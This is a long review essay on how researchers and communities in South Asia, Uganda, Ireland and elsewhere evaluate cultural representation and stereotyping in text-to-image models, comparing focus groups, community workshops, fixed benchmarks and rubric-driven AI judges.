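In 2023, Qadri and colleagues published the first study of text-to-image models centred on people from non-Western communities. The 36 participants knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh well. Seventeen were academics, nine worked in fields such as museums and the arts, and the other ten drew mainly on lived experience. Each attended two 90-minute focus groups with people who knew the same country. Between the two sessions, participants suggested prompts, which the researchers developed into a set of 120. Four models, including DALL-E, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, generated the images.

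The participants described three kinds of failure. Sometimes the models did not recognise the subject. Heer Ranjha is a Punjabi love story about a couple from the countryside, but the images showed only a man, dressed like a monarch. They also defaulted to a dominant culture. "A house of worship" produced American-looking churches, and "Bangladeshi Language Day" produced images with Hindi writing. The third failure was stereotyping. A prompt about people spending their day in Peshawar gave one participant a dusty street with a few rickshaws, but none of the city's markets, frescoes or old woodwork.

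The participants expected accuracy for subjects with an established appearance, such as the Badshahi Mosque in Lahore or the Indian politician Indira Gandhi, and for essential details, such as the equipment in a cricket match, but they thought absolute accuracy was impossible for "a South Asian family". They were thus already separating questions that have a checkable answer from those that don't, two years before the paper on thick evaluation.

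Participants noticed different problems depending on who they were. Those from Pakistan and Bangladesh were much more likely than the Indian groups to complain that "South Asian" images looked Indian. A Dalit academic (Dalits are at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy) pointed out that a prompt for a Dalit family celebrating the festival of Diwali had produced an upper-caste celebration. A rater who merely lived in India might have accepted that image.

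The study shows that these failures occurred but not how often, and Qadri and colleagues say it was not a systematic evaluation. Focus group participants had to speak English and may have been mostly urban and upper-class. The researchers also chose which images participants saw, so they describe the work as "community-centered rather than participatory". Some participants doubted whether their traditions should be in these models at all, which is a question of consent as much as accuracy.

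*Do Generative AI Models Output Harm while Representing Non-Western Cultures* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2024) reports on five focus groups held in late 2023, each with five Indian participants from various regions. The researchers took common themes from the participants' own prompts and generated images in front of them with Stable Diffusion 2.1, four at a time. Participants could then suggest follow-up prompts and see whether a better prompt would fix a bad image, but often it did not.

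From these sessions the team identified two harms that earlier classifications had not named. One was exoticism, the exaggeration of particular features of a culture, often at the expense of accurate detail. The model drew Indian women in saris even when participants asked for "Indian women in suits". Its image of a woman from South Bombay, one of the richest areas in India, looked much like the village women it had drawn for "Indian woman". Users who get a stereotype from a vague prompt can usually add detail, but doing so did not remove the stereotype for these participants.

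The team uses "cultural misappropriation" to mean putting details from one culture or subculture where they do not belong. For "Indian breakfast", participants expected the four images to show breakfasts from different regions, but each plate mixed foods from several. Images of "Indian dance" showed what participants took to be Odissi, a classical dance from eastern India. Odissi dancers traditionally wear their headpiece towards the back of the head, but the dancers in the images had ornaments above the forehead. A check limited to whether the food or jewellery was Indian would have missed these mistakes, because they lay in how the details were combined.

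The evidence comes from 25 people and one old model. Nine of the participants were from southern India and only one was from central India, so another group might have noticed different mistakes.

### Thick evaluation in practice

In their 2025 study of how people reach such judgements, Qadri and colleagues recruited 37 participants (11 in Sri Lanka, 11 in Pakistan and 15 in India). Local partners advised the researchers on which social differences to include, since these vary by country. Hindus, for example, are a minority in Sri Lanka and Pakistan but not in India.

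Participants first wrote prompts from their own experience, combining an identity with a place or event. One was for a group of Punjabi women in front of the Wazir Khan Mosque in Lahore. A researcher generated the images, and each participant commented alone on whether their own images were a good representation, so they formed an opinion before hearing anyone else's. The team deliberately did not define "good" or "representation". Participants then joined four-hour workshops, in person in Sri Lanka and Pakistan and online in India, where they discussed what they wanted from such images, tried to improve them through repeated prompting, and talked about the results. The paper does not name the image model, so it is evidence about how people judge images, not about the quality of any particular system.

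The researchers grouped the comments into five dimensions:

- Incorrectness means getting something wrong that has one definite physical form. Sri Lankan participants could not get a correct image of the Lotus Tower, their country's tallest structure.
- Missingness is the absence of things people expect to see. One Sri Lankan participant said that the images never showed post offices, railway stations or beaches, although the country is an island.
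- Specificity is whether details belong to the particular region or group. A participant from Assam, in north-east India, thought that the saris in some images looked northern, or what she called "mainstream India".
- Coherence is whether the parts of an image belong together. A Sri Lankan participant found Tamil clothing and Chinese-looking lanterns in one image, and no symbol of the Sinhalese new year. In another image, people were boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship, which an Indian participant said nobody does.
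- Connotation is what the image suggests. A Pakistani participant objected that all the people in his images had beards, which the group saw as a Western stereotype. He pointed out that one of the men in the workshop had none.

These dimensions require different amounts of knowledge. Anyone can check the Lotus Tower against a photograph, but a person has to know how people behave at a gurdwara to object to the boats. The beards are even harder to judge because many Pakistani men do have beards. The problem, as with the bacon and eggs, is the repetition.

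The right answer also depended on the setting. A participant from Kashmir said including women in hijabs might count as diversity in the West or elsewhere in India, but Muslims are the majority where she lives. For her, diversity meant also showing Muslim women without hijabs and women who are not Muslim. A Pakistani participant said crop tops were "very me", but she would still expect a picture of a bazaar to show women in traditional clothes. A test that rewarded hijabs, or Western clothes, in every picture would get some of these cases wrong.

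Discussion revealed differences in custom that individual ratings would have hidden. In the Pakistani workshop, a participant from the northern region of Gilgit-Baltistan said that people in Skardu celebrate the holiday of Nauroz with egg-breaking contests. Another, from Gilgit, described music and sports, and a third had never heard of Nauroz in Lahore or Karachi. If the three had rated an image of the festival separately, their scores might have differed, and a researcher could have mistaken this for carelessness.

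Other disagreements were about what a picture is for. Participants in the same workshop debated whether images of Pakistani cities should include electricity poles or look "very clean" to counter stereotypes, a question that more knowledge of Pakistani streets would not settle. One participant said that officials and ambassadors would want a flattering picture, while she and others wanted the poles and stray cats.

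Qadri and colleagues want both thin and thick evaluation, and they accept that a fixed comparison suits landmarks and other things with a definite physical form. They object that researchers use thin measures for thick concepts, treating a score for recognisable objects as a score for cultural representation. They acknowledge that thick evaluation takes time and is hard to scale, and that which dimensions suit which method is, in their words, still a hypothesis to validate. Of their 37 participants, 30 were under 35 and 31 had an undergraduate or postgraduate education. Older or less educated people might have objected to different things.

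### Does it follow that no fixed test will do?

These studies give good evidence that many subjects have no single correct depiction. A fixed test can still judge images of such subjects. It can accept several answers, such as an Iranian family eating at a table or around a sofreh, and exclude answers that are wrong under any interpretation. There may be many ways to depict Bangladeshi Language Day, but Hindi writing in place of Bengali is a mistake in all of them. A test can also count how often something appears across a set of images. The participant who complained about the beards also complained about the pictures of women, and suggested that one image in four could show a woman from "a modern society", which any developer could turn into a rule.

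Exoticism is the best counterexample, because an automatic measure of it followed the focus groups by about a year. In *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*, Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025) had Stable Diffusion draw people from 16 countries doing everyday things, such as cooking, hiking and buying groceries. They generated 25 images for each prompt and used CLIP to compare the images for "person from Egypt cooking", for example, with those for "person from Egypt". The similarity should be high if the model draws the same costume every time, and low if it changes the clothes and setting to suit the activity.

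The average score was 0.40 for the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, and 0.74 for 13 countries of the Global South. Papua New Guinea scored highest, at 0.88. The model drew Papua New Guineans shirtless and in face paint whether they were cooking, at work or on a flight.

The 2023 focus groups also produced material for fixed tests. *Towards Globally Responsible and Human-Centered Text-to-Image Evaluations* (Qadri, Shelby and Denton, 2023) describes how participants' suggestions became a collection of more than 500 prompts. Some differ only in how specific they are, such as "a person in a marketplace", "a South Asian person in a marketplace" and "a Bangladeshi person in a marketplace", so a tester can see which group a model depicts by default at each level. The paper presents community studies as a complement to methods that scale better.

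A supporter of benchmarks can therefore accept everything Ryle and Hall said about meaning and still favour fixed tests. Communities could identify the problems, or even write the criteria, as in the rubrics of Johnson and colleagues, and software could then judge the images. This is the most serious objection to relying on workshops, because those who raise it accept the community's authority and dispute only that the community needs to judge each time.

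One reply is that a fixed measure captures only part of what people meant. Ghosh and colleagues measure how similar the images are, which doesn't measure whether a costume is demeaning. If the model had drawn every Sudanese person in the same business suit, the score could have been as high as for the white robes and turbans it actually drew. CLIP may also be worse at telling apart pictures from countries that were rare in its training data, which would raise those countries' scores whatever the images showed. The team argues that CLIP adds no bias because Stable Diffusion uses it too, but if both have the same weakness, the comparison could still mislead.

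The measure can also miss a group entirely. The United States had the lowest score, 0.36, so it appeared to have no problem. But when the researchers added the word "Indigenous" to the prompts and looked at the pictures, they found people in traditional headgear and clothing in every activity. The model drew feathered headgear even when the prompt asked for caps. The researchers had to think of checking this, because a fixed set of country names would not have prompted them to. They were not members of the group themselves, though. All four grew up in India, and they encourage readers to form their own interpretations of the images.

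A second reply is that people know some things they cannot put into words. Participants in the 2025 study often struggled to explain why an image was wrong and said things like "there's a vibe". Qadri and colleagues conclude that such knowledge may not fit into a rubric. That is a problem for written criteria, but an AI judge such as a Community Scorer can be trained on people's ratings without their reasons. It is also unclear how much weight a "vibe" deserves. The study did not measure whether people who sensed one agreed with each other, or whether they would have said the same a week later.

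The better reply is that the standard changes. A Punjabi participant said that her mother and grandmother used to cover their heads, but that she no longer sees village women doing so. Pictures that met a checklist from her grandmother's time would now be outdated. Discussion can change standards much faster. A Sri Lankan participant said that members of a group each notice different things, and that everyone would have "a more keen eye" the next time. A fixed test records what its authors had noticed and wanted when they wrote it, so someone has to keep revising it. None of these studies returned to the same people later, so they don't show how often revision is needed.

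The argument from interpretation therefore counts against fixed tests for only some judgements. Fixed tests can assess landmarks, known mistakes and repetition across a set of images. Members of the culture are still needed to find new problems, to judge connotation and many aspects of coherence, and to say when a standard is out of date.

Researchers already use thin checks to save participants' time. Johnson and colleagues changed how they prompted the model when the first images contained obvious errors, so that community members would not have to comment on them. For the 2023 focus groups, Qadri and colleagues replaced "A day in Lahore" with "People spending their day in Lahore", because the original prompt might produce a picture of daylight. The participants could then concentrate on cultural questions, but they saw better images than an ordinary user might get from the original prompt.

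## A planned benchmark that became a community assessment

Kiden and colleagues originally planned to build a benchmark by collecting the elements of culture that earlier research had measured, adding whatever was missing, and turning the list into a test. They dropped the plan after people they had invited to improve the list argued against using it as a test. Instead, they developed a six-step method in which members of a culture write down what they expect, rate the images and discuss them. They tried it on eight countries.

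The work was part of CulturAI, a year-long project at the universities of Nottingham and Southampton and King's College London that began in February 2025. An undated description from the University of Southampton gives a different aim, a framework for writing culturally sensitive prompts, so the project may have changed direction more than once. The paper came out as a preprint on 31 October 2025, and no journal or conference version seems to have followed. The Southampton repository holds only the original version by Kiden and colleagues, and the CulturAI website calls it a preprint.

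### What earlier studies had measured

In January and February 2025, the team searched Google Scholar for English-language research since 2021 on image generation and culture or bias, and followed up the references. They included 27 studies and sorted them by method.

| Method | What it involves | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Structured benchmark | Software checks a large set of outputs for cultural elements | 5 |
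| Hybrid | Automatic scoring with some human evaluation | 15 |
| Community-based | Members of the culture interpret and discuss images | 2 |
| Critical analysis | Researchers interpret a few images in depth | 5 |

C3 and CUBE both count as hybrids. The two community-based studies are the Indian focus groups run by Ghosh and colleagues and the work on thick evaluation by Qadri and colleagues.

These numbers are only a rough guide. The team describes the review as unstructured, and one study appears in two rows. Several of the hybrids test language models, not image generators. The table also leaves out the 2023 focus groups on Pakistan, India and Bangladesh, although the paper cites them elsewhere. But studies that use benchmarks or hybrids outnumber community-based ones by about ten to one, and a few such corrections would not change that overall pattern.

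One of the hybrid studies, by Zhang and colleagues (2024), found that automatic scores did not match people's perceptions, but also that people's ratings were often unreliable and hard to repeat. This helps explain why so many researchers mix methods.

The review mainly produced a long list of cultural elements, such as skin tone, cuisine, rituals and games. The team took the list to the workshops as the basis for their benchmark.

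### Why the experts objected

Kiden and colleagues held three online workshops in March and April 2025, with 34 participants from countries including Bangladesh, Kenya, Lebanon, Mexico, Somalia and Switzerland. Twenty-nine called themselves experts in a relevant subject, such as cultural studies or AI, and five took part as members of the public. The team found participants through its own networks, LinkedIn and referrals from other participants.

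Each workshop lasted two hours. Participants first generated images together in Gemini, which the team chose because it was free. They started with a general prompt and added details, so "children engaging with technology" became African children and then children in a Congolese village. Next they read the list of cultural elements and suggested additions. Finally, they discussed how to judge images for two uses, a history book and a fantasy novel.

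Participants added many items to the list, including gait, tribal marks, satire, proverbs and disability aids. Some additions, such as accents, can hardly appear in a picture. A list that gets longer whenever new people read it is probably still incomplete, so a benchmark based on it would have doubtful content validity. That problem alone would not rule out a benchmark, because its developers could keep adding to the list.

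The participants who knew most about cultural studies raised a more basic objection, warning against any "universal test", partly because the right image depends on its use. Kiden and colleagues cite Gemini, which in 2024 produced racially diverse pictures of Nazi soldiers in an apparent attempt to enforce diversity whatever the user wanted. Such a picture could appear in a fantasy novel but would be false in a history book, and a scoring rule that rewards diversity everywhere would score it well in both. This is a good argument against one rule for all uses, though a benchmark could state the intended use in each prompt and score accordingly.

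Their other reason was that assessors need specialised knowledge of the culture. The pictures of children show how much can depend on the viewer. The general prompt produced children in something like a museum, while one British participant thought the Congolese children looked "very regimented". She thought the contrast sent a message, and compared such images to the ones aid organisations have long distributed. A South African participant thought the same Congolese picture reflected daily life in rural Africa. Someone checking the picture for children and technology would have had no reason to raise either point.

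A participant from Portugal argued that heritage belongs to communities, so developers can only find out whether a system works by asking them: "They are the ones who know their heritage." Neither this view of heritage nor UNESCO's similar definition implies that members must judge every image. An outsider with a good reference book could notice that a picture shows the wrong country's flag.

Participants also had trouble putting their reactions into words. A woman from Switzerland said that all the images felt "kind of off" and unsettling, but that she couldn't really describe why. Kiden and colleagues take such remarks as evidence that numbers cannot measure everything that matters about culture. But the same woman wondered whether she was biased because she knew a machine had made the pictures, so her unease may have been about AI images in general. The workshops did not mix in unlabelled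 real photographs, which would have helped to separate that unease from reactions to how the images portrayed culture.

The participants still suggested counts, yes-or-no questions, rankings and rating scales for the parts of culture that suit them, but warned that relying too heavily on these could "rig" an assessment against what a community feels. They also discussed when developers should involve communities, what models should refuse to draw and who should control cultural data. The study changed direction because of the objections to a universal test, and the team kept the list as a guide for discussion and a source of prompts.

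### The six steps

The team developed the method by testing and revising it on their own cultures. The Irish group's prompt for a birthday party shows how the method works.

1. **Positionality.** Each evaluator writes a short statement of who they are, including their age and their connection to the culture. For the Irish group, it mattered whether someone still lived in Ireland, because those who had moved abroad reacted more strongly to pictures of people drinking.
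2. **Text prompts.** The evaluators agree on a theme and an exact template, here "Generate an image of a birthday party in [country]". Everyone uses the same words.
3. **Initial reflection.** Before seeing any pictures, each evaluator writes down what the image should and should not include. An Irish evaluator might expect a cake, candles and relatives in a living room. Writing this first keeps the image from influencing the expectation.
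4. **Image generation.** They fill in the blank and generate at least three images with each model, since a single picture could be a fluke.
5. **Evaluation.** Each evaluator compares every image with the expectations and fills in a spreadsheet. Other people from the same culture also do this, after writing their own statements and expectations.
6. **Final reflection.** The evaluators meet to discuss how the images represent their culture and where they disagree.

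In the spreadsheet, evaluators rate how well the image responds to the prompt, how well it reflects real life and how coherent it is, each on a five-point scale. They then record whether it contains stereotypes or demeaning connotations, and which ones. They also rate their satisfaction and pick one of five faces to show their emotional reaction. In text boxes, they describe which expectations the image met or failed to meet, and why.

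The Irish evaluators gave very low marks to the birthday pictures, which showed leprechaun hats, shamrocks, Irish flags and a lot of green and gold. One evaluator thought the model had taken the prompt as a request for "an Irish-themed birthday party". A developer could have learned from the scores that something was wrong, but not that the model had made a birthday in Ireland look like St Patrick's Day. The evaluators might not have needed a meeting to explain this, though, since one of them could have written it in one of the text boxes.

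Discussion of the Irish family pictures brought out a concern that the ratings had missed. The group's emotional ratings were fairly positive, and the evaluators laughed at a family gazing at a pint of Guinness. As they talked, they became more concerned about how many of the pictures included alcohol, and one said that everybody must think the Irish do nothing but drink. The harm came from the repetition, as with the beards in the Pakistani workshop run by Qadri and colleagues.

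### Uganda and Switzerland

The team applied the method to Ireland, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, South Korea, Switzerland and Uganda. They used 13 prompts, including ones for a person, a breakfast, a landmark and a mythical figure. They generated three images for each prompt and country with Gemini's web app, for a total of 312. For each country, a member of the team rated the images and then recruited two outside evaluators from the same culture to rate them too, making 16 outside evaluators in all.

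The average ratings for coherence and realism were close to neutral. Evaluators found stereotypes in nearly 75% of the images, and about half of those had demeaning connotations. In five of the eight groups, evaluators complained that the clothes came from the right culture but were too ornate or did not suit the people's age or surroundings. The Pakistani group recognised the shalwar kameez, the national dress, but said it looked like a stage costume. The Kazakh group found Uzbek, Mongolian, Chinese and Russian features mixed into pictures of their country.

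Ugandan evaluators judged 60% of their images demeaning, the highest share of any group. Swiss evaluators found stereotypes in all of their images but judged none demeaning.

The discussions offer an explanation. Gemini showed Uganda as rural and poor even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital. One evaluator objected that a house "does not have to be a grass-thatched hut in 2025". Another worried that the pictures would put off tourists and hurt the economy. The Swiss images showed mountains, traditional clothing and cheese. Reyes-Cruz, Kiden and colleagues (2025) write in *Response to call for input for EMRTD Study*, their submission to the UN human rights office, that the Swiss government often uses the same stereotypes to promote tourism. The Swiss evaluators saw an idealised picture that their own country had helped to spread, and felt that Switzerland had some control over its image,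 while the Ugandans saw a picture of Uganda that outsiders might believe.

A benchmark that counted only stereotypes would have ranked Switzerland worst, with a rate of 100%, and a developer using it might have improved images of Switzerland before images of Uganda. But Uganda ranks worst on whether the images are demeaning. This difference supports asking members of a culture about harm, since an outsider can recognise a cliché without knowing whether it hurts anyone. The team found this difference by asking all eight groups the same two yes-or-no questions, so it does not show that a fixed questionnaire fails.

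The Swiss and Ugandan evaluators looked at different pictures, so the contrast also doesn't show that Swiss and Ugandan people have different standards. The pictures of Uganda were less flattering and, for Kampala, plainly wrong. Swiss evaluators might have objected just as strongly if Gemini had drawn Zurich as a village of wooden huts.

### Disagreement within the groups

The team measured agreement within each group with Krippendorff's alpha. Averaged over the seven rated questions, alpha ranged from 0.53 in Pakistan and 0.42 in Ireland to 0.01 in South Korea and −0.06 in Nigeria, where the evaluators agreed no more than by chance. The ratings behind three of the disagreements are below.

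| Prompt | Question | Researcher | First outside evaluator | Second outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person in Switzerland | Is it coherent? (1 to 5) | 5 (French-speaking) | 4 (French-speaking) | 1 (German-speaking) |
| A person in Nigeria | Is it demeaning? | No (man) | Yes (woman, 40) | No (man, 40) |
| A person in Nigeria | Are you satisfied? (1 to 5) | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| A person in Songdo, a district of Incheon in South Korea | Is it demeaning? | Yes (woman) | No (woman, 57) | No (man, 57) |

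The Swiss picture showed lederhosen, the leather shorts of Bavaria in southern Germany. The German-speaking evaluator recognised them as foreign, but the two French speakers did not. Being Swiss did not give them the knowledge to spot this factual mistake, which a costume historian from anywhere could have caught. The average score is 3.3, or "somewhat coherent", a view none of the three evaluators held, and a majority vote would have passed the image.

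The three Nigerian evaluators disagreed about the portraits, and no reference book could settle the disagreement. The two men were satisfied with the portraits and did not find them demeaning, while the woman was dissatisfied and found them demeaning. She was the only one of the three still living in Nigeria, so her reaction could be related to her gender, where she lives, or neither. The group as a whole judged only 3% of its images demeaning. Someone who read only that figure would conclude that Nigerians were content with how Gemini depicted them, and would not learn that the only evaluator living in the country objected to some of the portraits.

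In the Korean group, the youngest evaluator objected to faces with "double eyelids", a crease in the upper lid that many Koreans consider attractive. She thought the images reinforced lookism, or discrimination based on appearance. The other two, both aged 57 and from outside the research team, did not find them demeaning. Kiden and colleagues suggest that younger Koreans may be more sensitive to the issue. But the youngest evaluator was also the group's only member of the research team. Someone who studies cultural harm for a living may notice more of it than other people her age, so the disagreement could reflect her age, her work or both.

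The team also suggests that similar people agree more, since the Pakistani and Irish groups each consisted of women in the same age range. The Irish figures support this only in part. The Irish evaluators agreed well on whether images responded to the prompt (alpha 0.61) and reflected real life (0.73), but hardly at all on stereotypes (0.01).

Some of the averages are also misleading. The Swiss group scored 1.00 for both stereotypes and demeaning connotations because its members gave the same answer for every image. Alpha has no defined value when every answer is identical, so the 1.00 seems to be a convention. Leaving out those two questions reduces the Swiss average from 0.29 to about 0.01.

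Kiden and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their raters' backgrounds and deliberately recruit varied groups. They do not treat disagreement as error to be averaged away. Without knowing the raters' backgrounds, a reader would have seen the lederhosen scores as noise.

### How much weight the results can bear

With three evaluators per country, one person can change a result greatly. If one marked every image as demeaning and the others marked none, the group's average would be 33%. The team acknowledges that the samples are too small for firm statistical conclusions and uses the numbers to find patterns worth discussing. The 60% for Uganda is therefore better read as a strong complaint from three people than as an estimate of what Ugandans think.

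The outside evaluators were also a convenience sample, recruited because they were easy to reach. Thirteen of the 16 were women. In each group, one of the three evaluators had helped design the study, and that person also led the discussion and wrote the summary. The paper's total of 59 participants probably includes nine researchers, because the workshops and the outside evaluators account for only 50. The team is open about its members' participation and defends it as a first-person method, in which researchers study their own experience. The team also says that some members think the risks of image generators may outweigh the benefits. The approach gives the researchers close knowledge of each culture, but the ratings are not independent of the people testing the method.

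The 75% figure depends heavily on the prompts. Four of the 13 are for something "typical" or "traditional", such as a typical family or a traditional celebration, and another is for a mythical figure. Such prompts encourage stereotypes, so the rate for everyday requests could be lower.

Every prompt also names a country, city or culture, so the ratings don't measure what Gemini draws when the user doesn't specify one. The evidence about Western defaults comes from the workshops, and larger tests have since supported it. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) examined 1,600 images from each of two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5, made with prompts such as "a human being". White people dominated both models' results, and some other groups were absent from one or the other.

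All the prompts were in English, which the team lists as a limitation. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026), a later study that gave several models the same tasks in English and Korean, suggests that this could matter, at least for South Korea. When Google's Nano Banana 2 generated photographs, its bias score was 17.4 percentage points higher for the Korean prompts. Korean speakers who prompt in their own language may therefore get worse pictures than the ones the Korean group rated. VisionValueBench found little difference between English and Chinese, but it measured values such as individualism, not stereotypes.

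The same study found that, with English prompts, Nano Banana 2's bias score was 27.5 points higher for comics than for photographs. This difference supports the workshop participants' point about intended use. But the team then left intended use out of all 13 prompts in its own test, so the evaluators had to judge each picture without knowing whether it would illustrate a history book or a fantasy novel.

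Gemini caused further problems. Images that different people generated from similar prompts within a short time often looked unusually alike. The team suspects that Google was reusing parts of recent results to save computing power, but could not confirm it. If so, three images from one prompt would understate the variety the model can produce, and some of the repetition that evaluators disliked would come from the web app rather than the model. Downloading an image also sometimes changed faces or clothing, and the evaluators rated the downloaded versions. Users of the app would see the same effects, so the ratings may still describe what people get from Gemini, but they are weaker evidence about the underlying model.

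This uncertainty also affects one of the main advantages Kiden and colleagues claim for discussion, that members of a culture can trace a misrepresentation to its source. Mexican evaluators blamed the 2017 Pixar film *Coco* for Day of the Dead decorations in pictures of ordinary life. Korean evaluators thought their images looked like television dramas. These guesses are plausible, but nobody in the groups could inspect the training data. They also could not tell whether the decorations came from a rewritten prompt. Urman and colleagues note that rewrites are visible through companies' programming interfaces but not on the ordinary web versions.

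### A fixed procedure with open content

The method that replaced the benchmark still resembles one. All eight groups used the same prompt templates, number of images and form, and the paper compares their average scores in a colour-coded chart of best and worst. The 13 prompts come from the list that was supposed to become the benchmark. The evaluators also filled in a kind of checklist, although Kiden and colleagues conclude that a rigid checklist would miss the subtleties of culture.

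A benchmark such as CULTIVate comes with a list of what a picture of each activity should show. Here, evaluators use a form to judge whether an image meets expectations, and they decide what those expectations are. The question "Does it reflect real life?" is the same in Kampala and Zurich, but the answer depends on what each evaluator knows about life there. The study shows that people from eight countries can follow one procedure without sharing a standard for what a breakfast or a birthday should look like. This useful result does not depend on the sample being representative.

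The separation is incomplete because the shared prompts and questions contain assumptions about culture. A prompt for a birthday party is useful only if birthday parties are a good subject for judging a culture. All the templates tie culture to a country, one of its towns, or a nationality, unless an evaluator fills in the name of another group. The team admits that it still equates culture with geography. A Rohingya evaluator could follow the six steps, but the eight national groups would not have uncovered the complete absence that the participant from Myanmar described in the workshops.

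The study gives weaker support to the claim that universal benchmarks cannot exist. The experts' warnings give reason to doubt that such a test would work, but the team never built its planned benchmark, so it could not compare the two approaches. The team could still have an AI judge score the same 312 images and check which of the groups' complaints the judge missed. The authors call benchmarks and rankings "powerful tools" for drawing attention to a model's limitations, as long as developers state clearly what each one covers.

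The expectations that evaluators write in the third step already resemble a marking guide. Software could apply them to thousands of new images, so evaluators wouldn't have to repeat the work for each model. But evaluators write these expectations before they see any images, and they may not think to rule out Bavarian shorts or a particular kind of eyelid until they appear in an image.

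## The case for standards written by communities and applied by software

People who write down their expectations before seeing any images will overlook some faults, so Johnson and colleagues first showed people a range of images of a familiar object and asked which ones a company could publish and why. Only then did they ask what a good picture needs. They turned the answers into a rubric and gave it to an AI judge to apply to new images.

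### Defining a concept before measuring it

The approach rests on a framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. They thought their colleagues paid too little attention to whether measurements reflected the concepts they were supposed to measure. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) explains that Adcock and Collier distinguished four levels: everything people might mean by a concept, a precise definition, a procedure for scoring, and the scores. Errors can arise between any level and the next.

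Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapted the framework to generative AI. They describe three steps that lead from the concept to the scores:

- Systematisation turns the broad concept into an explicit definition, tied to things people can observe.
- Operationalisation turns the definition into an instrument, such as instructions for raters or a trained model.
- Application uses the instrument on a sample of outputs.

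Suppose a tester wants to measure how much a chatbot demeans certain groups. People disagree about what is demeaning, so the tester might look for patterns that researchers have identified, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or diseases. The definition could be the number of such comparisons in each answer. The tester then operationalises this definition by deciding who will count the comparisons and writing instructions for the counting.

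Members of the groups can read such a definition and object to it. In an example from Wallach and colleagues, members might point out that the list omits calling people with disabilities "inspirational". A finished classifier is much harder to object to, because only specialists can easily see what it counts. Separating the steps therefore lets people without technical training take part in the most important decisions.

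Many researchers build a test without first defining in detail the concept it measures. Crowdworkers for two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models received only a general definition, so they had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. CULTIVate, the benchmark of cultural activities, has detailed definitions, but language models wrote them. Wallach and colleagues explain why communities should help define concepts but give little practical guidance on how, which Johnson and colleagues tried to work out.

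### Rubrics from three communities

Between December 2024 and April 2025, Johnson and colleagues held workshops with 27 people: ten blind or partially sighted people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. Tamil Nadu and Kerala are neighbouring states in southern India. Members of the research team who belonged to these communities chose six objects:

- a guide cane, which a blind person holds diagonally across the body to detect obstacles;
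- a braille notetaker, an electronic device for writing and reading braille;
- the pallanguzhi, a board game from Tamil Nadu played with shells or seeds;
- the mridangam, a two-headed drum used in South Indian classical music;
- the Kasavu saree, an off-white garment from Kerala with a gold border;
- the Chundan Vallam, or snake boat, which crews race at festivals in Kerala.

The Indian participants met in groups of four or five. Each blind participant came with a partner, usually sighted, and a researcher read out a description of every image. For guide canes, the descriptions always covered shape, material and colour, which may partly explain why the criteria for canes focus on those features.

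The researchers kept only criteria that participants agreed were essential, and worded each as a yes-or-no question. An image counts as culturally appropriate if it meets every criterion. The table shows the guide-cane rubric and results from a later test on 50 generated images.

| Criterion | Concern | Images that met it | AI judge agreed with human marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cane is not deformed | Function | 82% | 84% |
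| The handle is not curved | Function | 58% | 87% |
| It is a long stick, about five feet | Function | 68% | 72% |
| The body has white sections | Function | 100% | 98% |
| It has a tip at the bottom | Function | 94% | 95% |
| It is not a wooden walking stick | Recognisability | 100% | 96% |
| It has no decorative stripes, like a candy cane | Recognisability | 80% | 84% |
| All seven | | 40% | 84% |

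All three communities cared about function and recognisability. Function is whether someone could use the object for its purpose. Blind participants imagined holding the cane, and participants from Tamil Nadu looked for the mridangam's leather straps because players tune the drum with them. Recognisability is whether the picture keeps the features that distinguish the object from similar ones. A curved wooden stick works as a walking stick, but mostly sighted people use those, so blind participants were disappointed to see one in place of a guide cane. Another participant said that a Kasavu saree without the white cloth and gold border is "just a saree".

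These concerns explain criteria that might otherwise seem trivial. They also show that people who use an object can explain why details such as the straps on a drum matter, which a reference photograph can't do.

The rubrics, however, do not capture everything participants said. Blind participants consistently preferred pictures of notetakers with a braille keyboard, although many real notetakers have a QWERTY keyboard. Johnson and colleagues cite this as evidence that communities contribute wishes as well as facts. But the finished rubric accepts either keyboard, so a judge applying it would ignore the preference.

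The researchers checked the rubrics by applying them by hand to the workshop images. The results matched the participants' majority view for more than 80% of the images. This is a lenient test because the rubrics were based on the participants' comments on those same images. The rubrics were also stricter than the participants for all four Indian objects. All 16 workshop images failed the mridangam rubric, including two that most participants had rated as fit to show or as only needing improvement.

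### What a language model wrote instead

Johnson and colleagues had GPT-4o write a rubric for each object to see whether a language model could match the communities' rubrics, which would reduce the need for workshops. Its rubric for the Kasavu saree was close to the community's, except that it allowed silk as well as cotton. Its rubric for the braille notetaker required a screen or other display "for visual feedback", which is no use to a blind person. The community's rubric rules out devices that look like laptops or calculators with screens.

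Other mistakes were less obvious. GPT-4o's rubric for the guide cane specified a red band near the bottom. Workshop participants explained that red tape often means the user is deaf as well as blind, so an accurate picture of an ordinary white cane would fail the rubric. The mridangam rubric left out the black circle on each drumhead, which is necessary for the drum's tone. The snake boat rubric specified decorations such as colourful flags, whereas participants wanted a plain wooden bow.

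The comparison is small, though. It used one rubric per object from a model released in 2024, and the researchers themselves decided which criteria were wrong. Newer models may well not require notetakers to have screens. But more knowledge about an object still wouldn't show which of several accurate depictions a community prefers, so Johnson and colleagues expect participation to remain useful even when a model can describe an object fully.

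### Few generated images met every criterion

The researchers then generated 50 new images of each object, ten from each of five models: DALL-E 3, GPT Image-1, Flux.1 Dev, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. For each object, the researcher who led the work on the rubric marked the images by hand. GPT Image-1, the newest of the five, did far better than the others. It met every criterion in 90% of its guide cane images and 80% of its pallanguzhi board images, but in none of its snake boat images. Flux.1 Dev produced no appropriate images of any object.

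No model produced a snake boat that passed, mainly because only one boat in 50 met the criterion that the stern should be a straight, pointed tip angled slightly upward. The boat's rubric is also the longest, with ten criteria to the saree's five, which gives an image more ways to fail. The pass rates therefore don't show that the models draw boats worse than sarees.

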